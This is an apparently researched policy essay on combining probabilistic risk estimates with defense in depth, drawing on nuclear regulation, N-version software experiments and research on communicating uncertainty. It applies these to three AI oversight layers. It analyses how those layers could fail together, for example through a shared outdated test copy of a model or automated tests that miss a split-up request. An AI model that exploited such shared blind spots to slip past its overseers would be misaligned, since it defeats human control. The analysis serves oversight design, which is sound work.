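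Part of this caution may come from how the researchers translated the words. Their numerical version gave a 35 percent chance of harming civilians where the verbal version said "unlikely," which people typically take to mean about 16 percent, according to an earlier review the researchers cite. Participants saw the full scale of seven terms, which would have reduced the difference but perhaps not removed it. If this is the explanation, the numbers led to more caution because they kept readers from underestimating the danger, not because numbers in themselves make people more careful.

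Bodenberger and Thommes found that numbers can also make a gamble more attractive. They gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that might win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. People told that their ticket was "likely" to win asked for about 23 pence less than people told that they had a 75 percent chance, even when the comparison included only readers who took "likely" to mean roughly 75 percent. At 50 percent the difference was about 14 pence. The sample was small, with only 51 people in the numerical group, but the result suggests that numbers do not always lead to caution. The two experiments may have had different results because a raid can kill people, while a lottery ticket can only win money.

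The second experiment by Friedman and colleagues was less favorable to numbers. Participants estimated probabilities themselves for 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than officials who chose among seven phrases. They were too certain: their answers averaged 26 percentage points away from 50, compared with 19 for those using phrases. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers reduced the accuracy gap to between 6 and 11 percent, and the better half of the participants showed no significant gap.

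Training can probably correct some of this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An hour of training also improved the forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. But researchers in both studies could check the participants' answers, which is seldom possible for an estimate of joint failure.

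### What a range does to trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make them less credible. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 participants, on whether this fear is justified. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower."

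| Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or trust in the writers. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect, and trust in the writers by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss of trust in the writers did not recur in the second experiment.

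Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people, using COVID statistics, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*. Scimex reported that the study covered 12 countries and that giving a range slightly reduced trust in the numbers but not in their source, while a vague verbal caveat reduced trust in both. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source, and 23 of those studies had individually found no effect.

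Readers may not take in how wide a range is. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The original range was within 5 percent of the estimate on either side. In a range of 0.6 to 8.1 percent for a joint miss rate, the top is more than 13 times the bottom, yet a minister might well treat both ranges as ordinary margins of error. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of such research, reports that people sometimes respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, which may also tempt assessors to give a narrow range.

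Open disagreement among experts damages trust more. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* examined 48 studies and found that most negative effects came from experiments that presented uncertainty as conflict among scientists. The seven teams that analyzed the ammonia site would have faced this problem if they had published their estimates side by side. They could have protected their credibility by agreeing on one modest range, but this would have hidden the spread of their estimates, which was the best evidence of how little they knew.

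### From short-term forecasts to rare failures

The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that they can't tell from this data how well precision works for forecasts several years ahead. Their results apply most directly to the parts of AI oversight where forecasts can be checked quickly. An evaluator could estimate the chance that the review team will catch a planted flaw, learn the result within weeks and improve with practice, but an estimate of the joint miss rate could take decades to check.

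Verbal categories can also hide large relative differences between small probabilities. The lowest category on the official US intelligence scale extends up to 5 percent, so the same phrase would describe a joint miss rate of 0.1 percent and one of 3 percent. In the three-layer example, complete independence gives the first rate and a beta factor of 0.3 gives the second. This difference barely changes the Brier score. Forecasting 3 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent adds less than 0.001 to the expected score, while forecasting 60 percent when the true rate is 50 percent adds 0.01. A rounding test based on that score can therefore fail to detect a thirtyfold error in a small risk.

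Numbers also don't guarantee that people will handle small risks sensibly. In the lottery experiment, a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning was worth 2 pence on average, but people asked for about 75 pence whether they read the number or "exceptionally unlikely." The more numerate participants asked for less. The task may have been confusing, since the urn on the screen held only ten tickets, but the result gives no reason to assume that a minister shown a figure of 1 in 1,000 will grasp it.

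Words are therefore more likely to mislead the minister about what the assessors believe, while numbers are more likely to lead the assessors to claim too much certainty. A range next to the figure helps the minister see that the figure is uncertain, and it reduces trust only slightly. It doesn't help if the assessors have made the range too narrow, as in the 1975 Executive Summary, or if people repeat the headline figure without it. For the three oversight layers, assessors who disagreed about whether the beta factor was 0.05 or 0.3 could report a joint miss rate of "0.6 to 3 percent, depending on how often the layers share a blind spot," so the minister would also know what to investigate.

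## Diversity criteria and the experiments behind them

Diversity criteria require the layers to differ. Assessors who can't agree whether the beta factor is 0.05 or 0.3 may still agree that such differences would lower it. American nuclear regulators adopted diversity criteria in the 1990s, when computers were starting to be used in reactor safety systems and nobody could estimate how often the software would fail. The best evidence on whether people who work separately make different mistakes also comes from software.

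### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Two copies of a program contain the same errors and fail on the same inputs, unlike two pumps of the same model, which usually wear out at different times. N-version programming, which The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, is meant to solve this problem. Separate teams write programs from one specification, a computer runs them all, and the system uses the majority answer. The large gains its supporters expected depend on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, note that the Airbus A310 already used a pair of such programs to control its slats and flaps. Someone had also suggested buying mail-order software from hobbyists and relying on the vote to make up for its faults.

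In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

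Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 in 100 cases. But the published counts show that they failed together far too often. The last two rows of the table are averages over every possible pair and trio of programs.

| Per million tests | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more of the 27 programs fail | 1,255 | 126 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 | 0.4 |
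| All three programs in a trio fail | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

All three programs in a trio failed together about 7,000 times as often as independence predicts. Even so, these joint failures were about 640 times rarer than failures of an average program, which failed 702 times per million tests. The experiment is strong evidence against assuming independence, but it also shows that separately written programs can give a lot of protection.

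Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as others. One common mistake was in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Programmers measured the angle between the points but accounted for only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, that make a line.

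But programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight tests made more than one of the four fail.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson also said they had not shown that N-version programming doesn't work. About two decades later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

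### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already developed a mathematical model of such failures. Its central quantity, θ(x), can be read as the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. One program's overall failure rate is the average of θ across all inputs, written E[θ]. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the average of θ²:

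P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the answer under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs vary in difficulty and can't be negative. Separate teams will therefore do worse than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty:

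P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In this example, two oversight layers again each miss 5 percent of easy flaws and 55 percent of hard ones, and one flaw in ten is hard for each layer.

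| Which flaws are hard | Share that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| The same flaws for both layers | 3.25% |
| Unrelated flaws, so that misses are independent | 1% |
| Different flaws, each easy for the other layer | 0.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the shared difficulty, and going beyond independence adds only a little. Littlewood and Miller's result shows what different methods could achieve, but the formula doesn't show whether hired attackers and automated tests, for example, tend to miss different flaws.

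Improving the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in programs, where debugging improves reliability but may reduce diversity. If all three oversight layers practice on the same published collection of flaws, each will probably miss fewer flaws, but those that remain are more likely to get past all three. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests because a shared set might have filtered out the faults that the programs had in common.

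### The criteria for reactor software

In older analog safety systems, engineers could usually assume that any shared failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion, but a software error can disable every backup at the same moment. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the NRC, Preckshot considered it impossible to list every software error that might do this, so his method doesn't require a list of errors or a probability for any of them.

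Analysts first divide the safety system into blocks, such as individual computers, whose internal failures should not spread to other equipment. They assume that all identical blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, during an accident at the plant. Then they check whether the remaining equipment would keep radiation within legal limits. They repeat this for each set of identical blocks and each accident in the plant's safety report.

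Analysts compare blocks on six kinds of diversity to decide which ones count as identical. Preckshot ranked the possible differences within each kind by how much they help.

| Kind of diversity | Most effective difference | Least effective difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Same technology with the parts arranged differently |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of the same design |
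| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and injecting boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | The same quantity, measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

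Some of these rankings reflect experience with differences that turned out to be superficial. Two manufacturers may buy the same circuit board from one supplier and sell it under their own labels. Engineers once valued mixing relays that shut the reactor down when they lose power with relays that do so when they receive it, but this helped less than they expected. In software, a single instruction can produce this difference between two systems.

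Preckshot also warned that diversity is different from quality. An organization that has never built a reactor protection system may well make different mistakes from an experienced one, but it may also make more fundamental ones. Diverse equipment gives no protection if it depends on something shared, so analysts also have to check for independence.

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners approved a four-point position that made this kind of analysis a requirement:

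- The applicant must assess whether the design deals adequately with shared failures.
- The assessment must combine each possible shared failure with each accident in the safety report, using realistic assumptions.
- If a shared failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of performing that function or a different one, with documented reasons why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.
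- The control room must have separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions.

The third point depends on the word "unlikely," but the position doesn't give a probability range for it. Applicants and regulators can therefore disagree about whether two systems differ enough, even if they agree about every fact in the analysis.

### Turning diversity back into a number

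That disagreement caused trouble in practice. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) reports that plant owners who followed Preckshot's guidance typically concluded that human diversity was the only kind they could claim without much regulatory uncertainty. This was unfortunate, because Preckshot had called human diversity the hardest kind to assess, and Knight and Leveson had relied on it when they recruited separate programmers at two universities.

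The NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to work out how much diversity is enough. The laboratory's researchers studied designs in nuclear plants, aircraft, spacecraft, railways and chemical plants, and recommended three combinations of differences. The strongest combination uses fundamentally different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, where an analog system backs up a digital one. The second uses different kinds of digital technology, and the third uses, at a minimum, different processors. Both add other differences to make up for the greater similarity.

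An appendix also describes a way to score strategies. Each difference earns points based on its rank within its kind of diversity and how often 15 existing strategies used that kind. For example, using two fundamentally different technologies earns 50 points, sensing different quantities through different physical effects earns 43, and using different programming languages earns 7. The 15 strategies averaged 271 points, which the researchers set as the pass mark.

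The points are based on what engineers chose to do, not on records of failures, and popular choices are not necessarily effective. The average also excludes designs that didn't rely on diversity, including those from NASA and the aviation industry, which relied on highly mature development processes instead. Because the pass mark is an average, some of the designs used to set it must fall below it. The researchers tested the score on two other American designs, and both passed, but this shows only that the score agrees with earlier judgments.

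The NRC now tells its staff not to treat the score as sufficient on its own. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides reviews of digital safety systems, says the method "has not been benchmarked." Nobody knows how much less often a system that scores 1.07 times the pass mark fails than one that scores 0.9, although the scores look like measurements.

### The policy since 2023

In May 2023 the commissioners widened the four-point position to allow a risk-informed approach. An applicant can now omit a diverse backup if it shows that a shared failure is not risk significant or that another measure deals with it adequately.

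To do this, the applicant can set the probability of the shared failure to 1 and calculate how much the core damage frequency rises, so it doesn't have to estimate how often the software fails. If the increase is less than one in a million per year, and the increase in large early releases of radioactivity is less than one in 10 million per year, the NRC considers ordinary design and testing practices sufficient. The minister could likewise assume that all three oversight layers miss a flaw and ask how much harm would follow. A model that can do little damage may not need three different layers.

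This use of numbers avoids the weakest input, but the rest of the risk model must still be sound. The NRC warns its reviewers that some plant models leave out details of digital systems or connections between them. It also lets applicants assign a shared failure a probability below 1 if they can justify that value as conservative, which brings back the dispute over how likely such a failure is.

An applicant can also rule out a shared failure by testing, but only if the system is simple enough to test with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. An AI model that accepts ordinary language could never meet that standard.

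### Applying the criteria to the three layers

The same kind of analysis can be applied to the three oversight layers. Evidence corresponds roughly to signal diversity, and method to functional diversity. Staff and funding are forms of human diversity, since whoever pays for a layer influences its priorities. Legal power has no close equivalent in a reactor, but it determines what outsiders get to see. For example, the evaluator and the institute may be able to examine only what the developer chooses to give them. For each criterion, the assessor then assumes that whatever the layers share has failed.

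| Criterion | What the layers share | Layers it could disable | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The test copy of the model | All three | Nothing |
| Method | Automated tests | Review team, part of the evaluator's work | Hired attackers at the evaluator and the institute |
| Staff | Assumptions learned at the developer | Review team, evaluator | Institute |
| Funding | The developer's money | Review team, evaluator | Institute |
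| Legal power | The developer's control over access | Evaluator, institute | Review team |

The test copy is clearly the first thing to fix. The fault tree gave the same priority, but only after someone had estimated how many flaws enter through late changes. Giving the institute a legal right to test the released version would address both the first row and the last. In two rows of the table, the institute is the only layer left, so cutting its budget would do more harm than a count of layers suggests.

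For the method row, automated tests that send one request at a time would miss the split-up request in the example wherever they ran. Hired attackers might find it, but if the evaluator and the institute hire the same firm, they are less diverse than they appear, like two computers with the same circuit board.

These layers could score well enough to pass because they have different employers, partly different methods and some independent funding, even though one outdated test copy would defeat all of them. Adding up differences makes sense only after the assessor has ruled out any single shared cause that could disable every layer.

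The analysis doesn't show how likely each row is. If the developer never changed a model after making the test copy, the first row would hardly matter, and any money the minister spent on preventing it would be wasted. To rank the remaining rows, the assessor still needs a rough idea of how often each one happens.

### Whether more diverse systems fail together less often

None of this nuclear guidance rests on a comparison between systems that meet the criteria and similar systems that don't. Preckshot described the data on common programming mistakes as "very sparse." Knight and Leveson tested programs developed separately, not programs deliberately built with different methods, and had no second group of programs for comparison. They cite an earlier finding that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had common faults, but a system whose versions share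 a fault can still benefit from the differences between them.

The Boeing 777's flight computers use three different processors, each with its own compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Boeing ran the same source code through all three compilers and found ten compiler errors, none of which appeared in more than one compiler. This supports using different tools, although an error in the source code itself would have reached all three computers.

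Researchers could test the criteria on oversight bodies by planting flaws and comparing how often both layers miss them in similar pairs and in deliberately different pairs. If the true joint miss rates were 3.25 and 1 percent, as in the earlier example, the test would need roughly 640 flaws for each arrangement to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot for human reviewers but feasible for automated tests. Similar experiments on software have become cheaper, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program from one specification.

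Until someone produces such evidence, the people who apply the criteria decide how much difference is enough. In the American nuclear system, the applicant writes the assessment and NRC staff review it, so the company that would pay for more diversity does not make the final decision. An AI developer that assessed its own oversight layers would have no outside reviewer, and it could easily present three contractors with similar methods as diverse.

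### What diversity costs

Each additional layer creates new ways for the whole system to go wrong. In a reactor, a diverse backup can start equipment unnecessarily, and two safety systems may send conflicting commands to the same valve, so designers need rules for which takes priority. The NRC notes that a partial start combined with a false signal of success may take operators longer to sort out than a complete failure.

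Oversight layers can also raise false alarms. Suppose each of three layers wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe models, and any objection stops a release. If all three always object to the same models, 5 percent of safe releases are held up. If their objections are independent, about 14 percent are. The differences that help the layers catch more flaws will often also make their false alarms overlap less, and someone has to settle the disputes. Railway engineers in Sweden could tolerate false alarms because their signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed, and a stopped train is usually safe. Delaying an AI model is usually safe too, but less so if the new version repairs a dangerous flaw in the old one.

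Choosing for diversity may also mean accepting a less effective layer. Suppose the minister can replace one of the three layers, each of which misses 10 percent of flaws, with a new one that shares none of their blind spots. If the existing layers are fully independent, the replacement lowers the joint miss rate only if it misses fewer than 10 percent of flaws. If they have a beta factor of 0.1, it can miss up to 59 percent and still lower the joint rate. A minister who uses diversity criteria to avoid estimating beta therefore still needs a rough idea of it to decide how high a miss rate to accept in exchange for diversity.

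## How nuclear regulators combine risk estimates with defense in depth

For decades, American nuclear regulators have judged the same plants by both risk estimates and layers of defense. Their decisions show when the two methods conflict, and whether anyone has found a way to decide that a plant has enough layers without relying on a numerical estimate.

### Structuralists and rationalists

At a 1999 conference, J. N. Sorensen and colleagues described two schools of thought about defense in depth. The NRC staff's 2013 *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* quotes their paper at length.

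Structuralists write the layers of defense into the regulations and the design. They ask what happens if a barrier fails, add a safeguard for that case, and then ask what happens if the safeguard fails. They also insist on a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting the harm. A reactor therefore needs a containment building and emergency plans no matter how unlikely its owner thinks a core melt is.

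Rationalists begin with a numerical target, such as a maximum core damage frequency. They use probabilistic risk assessment to check whether the plant meets the target, examine what the analysis leaves uncertain, and add layers of defense to compensate. They still use engineering judgment to decide how many layers are enough, but only after taking the calculations as far as they can.

Suppose two plants each have an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large radioactive release. At the first, core damage is expected once in 10,000 years, but a containment building would hold nine times out of ten. At the second, core damage is expected only once in 100,000 years, but there is no containment building. If the analysts overlooked a cause of core damage at both plants that occurs once in 10,000 years and leaves containment intact, the first plant's true risk is 2 in 100,000 and the second's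 is 11 in 100,000. For this reason, a careful rationalist would probably want a containment building at the second plant, but might waive it for a design that left little room for surprises, which a structuralist would not do.

Sorensen and colleagues saw two ways to proceed. Regulators could adopt the rationalist view throughout, making defense in depth a supplement to risk analysis. Or they could keep the structuralist view for the main lines of defense and apply the rationalist view at lower levels. Under the second option, every plant would still need a containment building, for example, but regulators could use risk estimates to help decide how many backup pumps it needed. Sorensen's group favored this compromise as pragmatic because it largely fitted the existing regulations.

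They still expected the rationalist view to provide "the strongest theoretical foundation" in the end. Its main advantage is that each layer has a purpose people can check, which is to compensate for a particular uncertainty. A structuralist can always ask what happens if the newest backup fails, so the structuralist view has no natural point at which to stop adding layers.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, made a similar case in May 1999. It wanted the agency to justify each defense-in-depth measure as necessary and sufficient, in terms as quantitative as possible. To balance preventing core damage against containing it, the committee proposed limits on core damage frequency, the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, and the uncertainty in the release estimate. It conceded that setting the uncertainty limit would take considerable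 judgment, especially for uncertainties that a PRA does not quantify. The proposal would thus have narrowed an open-ended argument about layers to a judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

A year later the committee advised that medical and industrial uses of radioactive material needed little defense in depth, because there were enough accident records to estimate those risks well. By the same reasoning, AI needs more layers of defense than most activities, because there are hardly any such records for it.

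### Risk estimates in a supporting role

The NRC had already adopted a version of the compromise in a 1995 policy statement, which encouraged wider use of PRA but said it should complement the traditional rules and support defense in depth. Responding to public comments on the draft, the commissioners said they did not intend PRA to replace those rules. The policy was consistent with the 1979 instructions, which had barred staff from basing decisions mainly on the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities. But it also allowed risk estimates as evidence against existing protections, because the commissioners wanted PRA to identify excessively conservative requirements as well as weaknesses.

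Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, turned this policy into a procedure for companies that want to change an operating plant. The change must comply with the regulations, preserve defense in depth and safety margins, and keep any increase in risk small. The company must also monitor the results. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. It will normally consider a larger increase, up to one in 100,000 per year, only if the plant's total core damage frequency is below about one in 10,000 per year.

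The guide's 2018 revision lists seven considerations for judging whether a change preserves defense in depth:

- The layers stay in reasonable balance, so that better prevention does not excuse weak containment.
- The plant does not rely too much on procedures and inspections to make up for weaker equipment.
- Redundancy, independence and diversity still match how often the plant will need a system, how serious its failure would be and how uncertain the analysts are.
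- Protection against common-cause failure remains adequate.
- Several barriers still separate the radioactive material from the public.
- Protection against human error remains adequate.
- The plant still meets the intent of its design criteria.

Suppose a company wants to test its emergency generators every two months instead of every month, and calculates that this would add 5 in 10 million to the yearly core damage frequency. The change passes the numerical test, but if one crew would now service all the generators on the same afternoon, a single mistake could disable them all. A reviewer would probably object to this risk of common-cause failure. The company's risk model would reflect the problem only if its analysts had thought to raise the beta factor, the fraction of generator failures assumed to have a shared cause.

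Changes that each fall within a numerical limit can together add much more risk. Twenty changes that each add 5 in 10 million would together add one in 100,000, so the guide also has reviewers consider the cumulative effect.

### Lessons from Fukushima

Well before Fukushima, risk studies had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important cause of core damage. In 1988 the NRC responded by requiring American plants to show that they could survive such a blackout, usually for four or eight hours, and some companies installed extra power sources. The two methods worked together here, as a risk estimate found the weakness and regulators added a layer to deal with it. But at Fukushima in 2011, the damaged reactors were without outside power for more than a week.

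Japanese and American regulators had both relied on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Nuclear Engineering International describes the criterion as a rudimentary form of defense in depth. It did not cover what happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami flooded generators and electrical panels together. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would also have missed this failure if its analysts had dismissed a wave of that height as too rare to include.

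In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Companies bought portable pumps and generators and stored them where a single disaster was unlikely to destroy them all. This structuralist measure didn't depend on estimates of how often tsunamis, floods or earthquakes would occur. The commissioners considered it necessary for "adequate protection," the minimum safety that American law requires, so they did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

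The two methods led to different conclusions about another proposal. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of American reactors with containments similar to Fukushima's, although the filters would have cost roughly $15 million per reactor and the benefits the staff could quantify did not justify the expense. The staff cited defense in depth among other qualitative reasons. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 but decided in 2015 not to require filters.

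An NRC task force had also called for a more coherent balance between defense in depth and risk considerations, and the staff compiled its 2013 history as part of the response. The commissioners rejected a proposal to set formal expectations for defense in depth, but they told the staff to keep the 2013 history as a reference, according to Drouin and colleagues, whose longer history grew out of this work.

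### A rule built around risk assessment

In March 2026 the NRC approved a new licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 53, that gives risk assessment a much larger role. *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) describes it as the first regulation on licensing American reactors in more than three decades. Companies can still apply under the older regulations, which prescribe many safety features for large water-cooled reactors. Part 53 instead lets applicants propose features suited to their own designs.

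The eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026) requires a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination of them. The applicant uses the results to choose which accidents to design against, decide which equipment matters most for safety, and judge whether the plant has enough defense in depth. The applicant must update this analysis at least every five years. It must also analyze a set of serious accidents using deliberately cautious assumptions, relying only on the plant's most strictly regulated equipment and on approved human actions. This second analysis doesn't depend on the calculated probability that each piece of equipment will work.

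Part 53 also requires defense in depth directly. Its definition of the term, as copied on the legal database Lexaris, requires at least two "independent and redundant layers" to compensate for uncertainties. The operative section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth* (2026), forbids an applicant to rely exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust." This is less strict than the single-failure criterion, which Part 53 drops, because a component may lack its own backup as long as the plant doesn't depend on that component alone across the whole range of accidents.

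In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) explained why it kept a separate requirement for layers. The older regulations provide defense in depth by prescribing particular barriers. The new rule does not prescribe them, so an applicant could otherwise propose to prevent accidents and do nothing to limit their consequences, or the reverse. The rule is close to the 1999 compromise because it requires more than one layer and leaves the details largely to risk analysis.

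It also partly answers the question of when to stop adding layers. The two-layer minimum requires no probability estimate. Beyond that minimum, the applicant must use the risk evaluation to show that its measures compensate for the remaining uncertainty. An equivalent AI rule could forbid a developer to rely on a single oversight layer, and no one would need to estimate a joint miss rate to enforce the ban. But the minister could not use the rule to determine whether three layers were enough.

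### Who decides what is safe enough

An applicant under Part 53 must propose an overall measure of its plant's risk and a target for that measure, and the NRC must accept both. The rule contains no numerical target. The NRC says applicants may use the objectives in its 1986 safety goals, which correspond to yearly risks for an individual of about 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. They may also propose something else, since a measure such as core damage frequency may mean little for a molten salt reactor.

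Meeting the target is not enough for a license. The commissioners hold that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'" The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, agreed that the overall risk measure should not be the only measure of safety, but asked the NRC to clarify the measure's role.

Other groups thought the agency had left too much open. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a pro-nuclear critique of the final rule, argues that the rule gives no transparent standard of acceptable safety. The institute expects most applicants to choose established benchmarks to avoid trouble, which would create an unofficial standard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, told the NRC that the requirement was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be as safe as existing ones. Since both supporters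 and critics of nuclear power want a clearer standard, the vagueness is probably a real defect.

The Breakthrough Institute predicted that the NRC's 1986 objectives would become compulsory in practice, which the NRC denies. The NRC has since issued a draft guide to acceptable risk measures and targets, with comments due by September 21, 2026. If nearly every applicant follows the guide, the prediction will have come true, though the targets will at least be public.

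### Objections to the calculated frequencies

In a public comment on the NRC's proposed rule, Romney Duffey objected to sorting accidents by their estimated frequency because low frequencies are "unverifiable outside of human experience." The NRC replied that the categories came from a well-established method that the commissioners had approved, but that doesn't show that anyone can check the frequencies. The NRC's example for very unlikely accidents uses a frequency of 5 in 10 million years. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that an accident is no more frequent than that would take about 6 million reactor-years without one, roughly 300 times the world's total operating experience.

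The NRC had a better answer to Duffey's related comment that a PRA can't include every scenario and that nobody can validate one by direct comparison with data. It agreed in part and pointed out that Part 53 does not rely entirely on PRA, since applicants must also analyze accidents with cautious assumptions and use engineering judgment. The NRC therefore accepts that the estimates are weak and limits how much depends on them.

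Another commenter disliked the phrase "risk performance objective," arguing that performance can be measured, while risk is "a calculated number, not a measurement." The NRC kept the phrase because it counts calculated results as a form of performance. The distinction matters because an inspector can watch a pump start, but can only check whether a plant meets its risk target by examining the company's model. New York's energy authority asked how the NRC would control the quality of these models and worried that the public would see only summaries. The NRC promised oversight similar to what operating reactors receive now, and said its reviewers would see more detail than under the older licensing process. Outsiders may still have trouble checking the calculations, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study.

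Many commenters, especially from industry, opposed a compulsory PRA, and the NRC agreed to allow other systematic evaluations. But it refused to let applicants base the whole design on one worst-case accident. Pessimistic assumptions can make a plant look safe enough while hiding which of its parts contribute most to the risk. The NRC thus wanted realistic estimates partly because they help rank those contributions, the use that has held up best since 1979.

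### Loose definitions and firm limits

"Defense in depth" has been defined loosely enough to cover almost anything. In 1967 a senior regulator described good design and workmanship as the first line of defense, so a company with one well-built safety system could claim to have two layers. Thirty years later Tom Kress told an NRC advisory subcommittee that defense in depth had come to include about everything the agency did. With so broad a definition, a regulator can justify any new demand as another layer, and a company can justify omitting a layer by pointing to all the others. Drouin and colleagues found the inconsistent definitions unsurprising, because authors had used the idea in whatever way suited their own documents. Part 53's definition leaves less room for this, though people can still disagree about whether two layers are independent.

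Fixed numerical limits cause a different problem. A draft of Part 53 would have required NRC approval for plant changes that reduced certain safety margins by 25 percent. Duffey warned that designers might then adjust the margins they built in or claimed so that later changes would not trigger a review. The NRC agreed that a fixed threshold could cause difficulties, removed it from the rule and left the matter to guidance. Duffey's warning was a prediction, but the incentive he described is plausible, and a legal limit on the joint miss rate would create a similar one.

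The two approaches conflict most sharply over the ban on relying exclusively on one safety feature. Two commenters objected that the ban would apply even if an applicant had already dealt with the uncertainty. The Breakthrough Institute argues that for reactors with strong inherent safety, such as designs that cool themselves without pumps, the ban can add complexity without materially reducing risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to extend the ban to accidents that applicants analyze with cautious assumptions, but the agency kept its version.

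The ban on relying on a single feature seems right for most new designs. An applicant who says that one feature is enough is claiming an extremely low failure probability, usually for a reactor with little or no operating history. General Electric made such a claim in 1969, when it put the chance of a failed shutdown at one in 400 trillion. The ban will sometimes force a company to pay for a layer that adds almost nothing to safety, but nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance.

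### A layer that the NRC removed

Part 53 is too new to have a safety record, but its treatment of aircraft crashes shows how risk assessment can replace a specific protection. Since 2009 the NRC had required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. The agency calculated the cost of this requirement but described its benefits only in words, mainly as "improvement in knowledge." The NRC did not consider the requirement necessary for adequate protection, so the benefits had to justify the cost, which was not the case for the portable pumps ordered after Fukushima.

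The proposed version of Part 53 included a similar requirement, but the final version does not. The NRC reasoned that better airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made such attacks much less likely, and that applicants would learn most of what they needed from their general risk evaluations. It concluded that the cost was no longer justified, but its explanation includes no estimate of the protection lost. In April 2026, the agency set a conditional end date of April 8, 2027, for the original rule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

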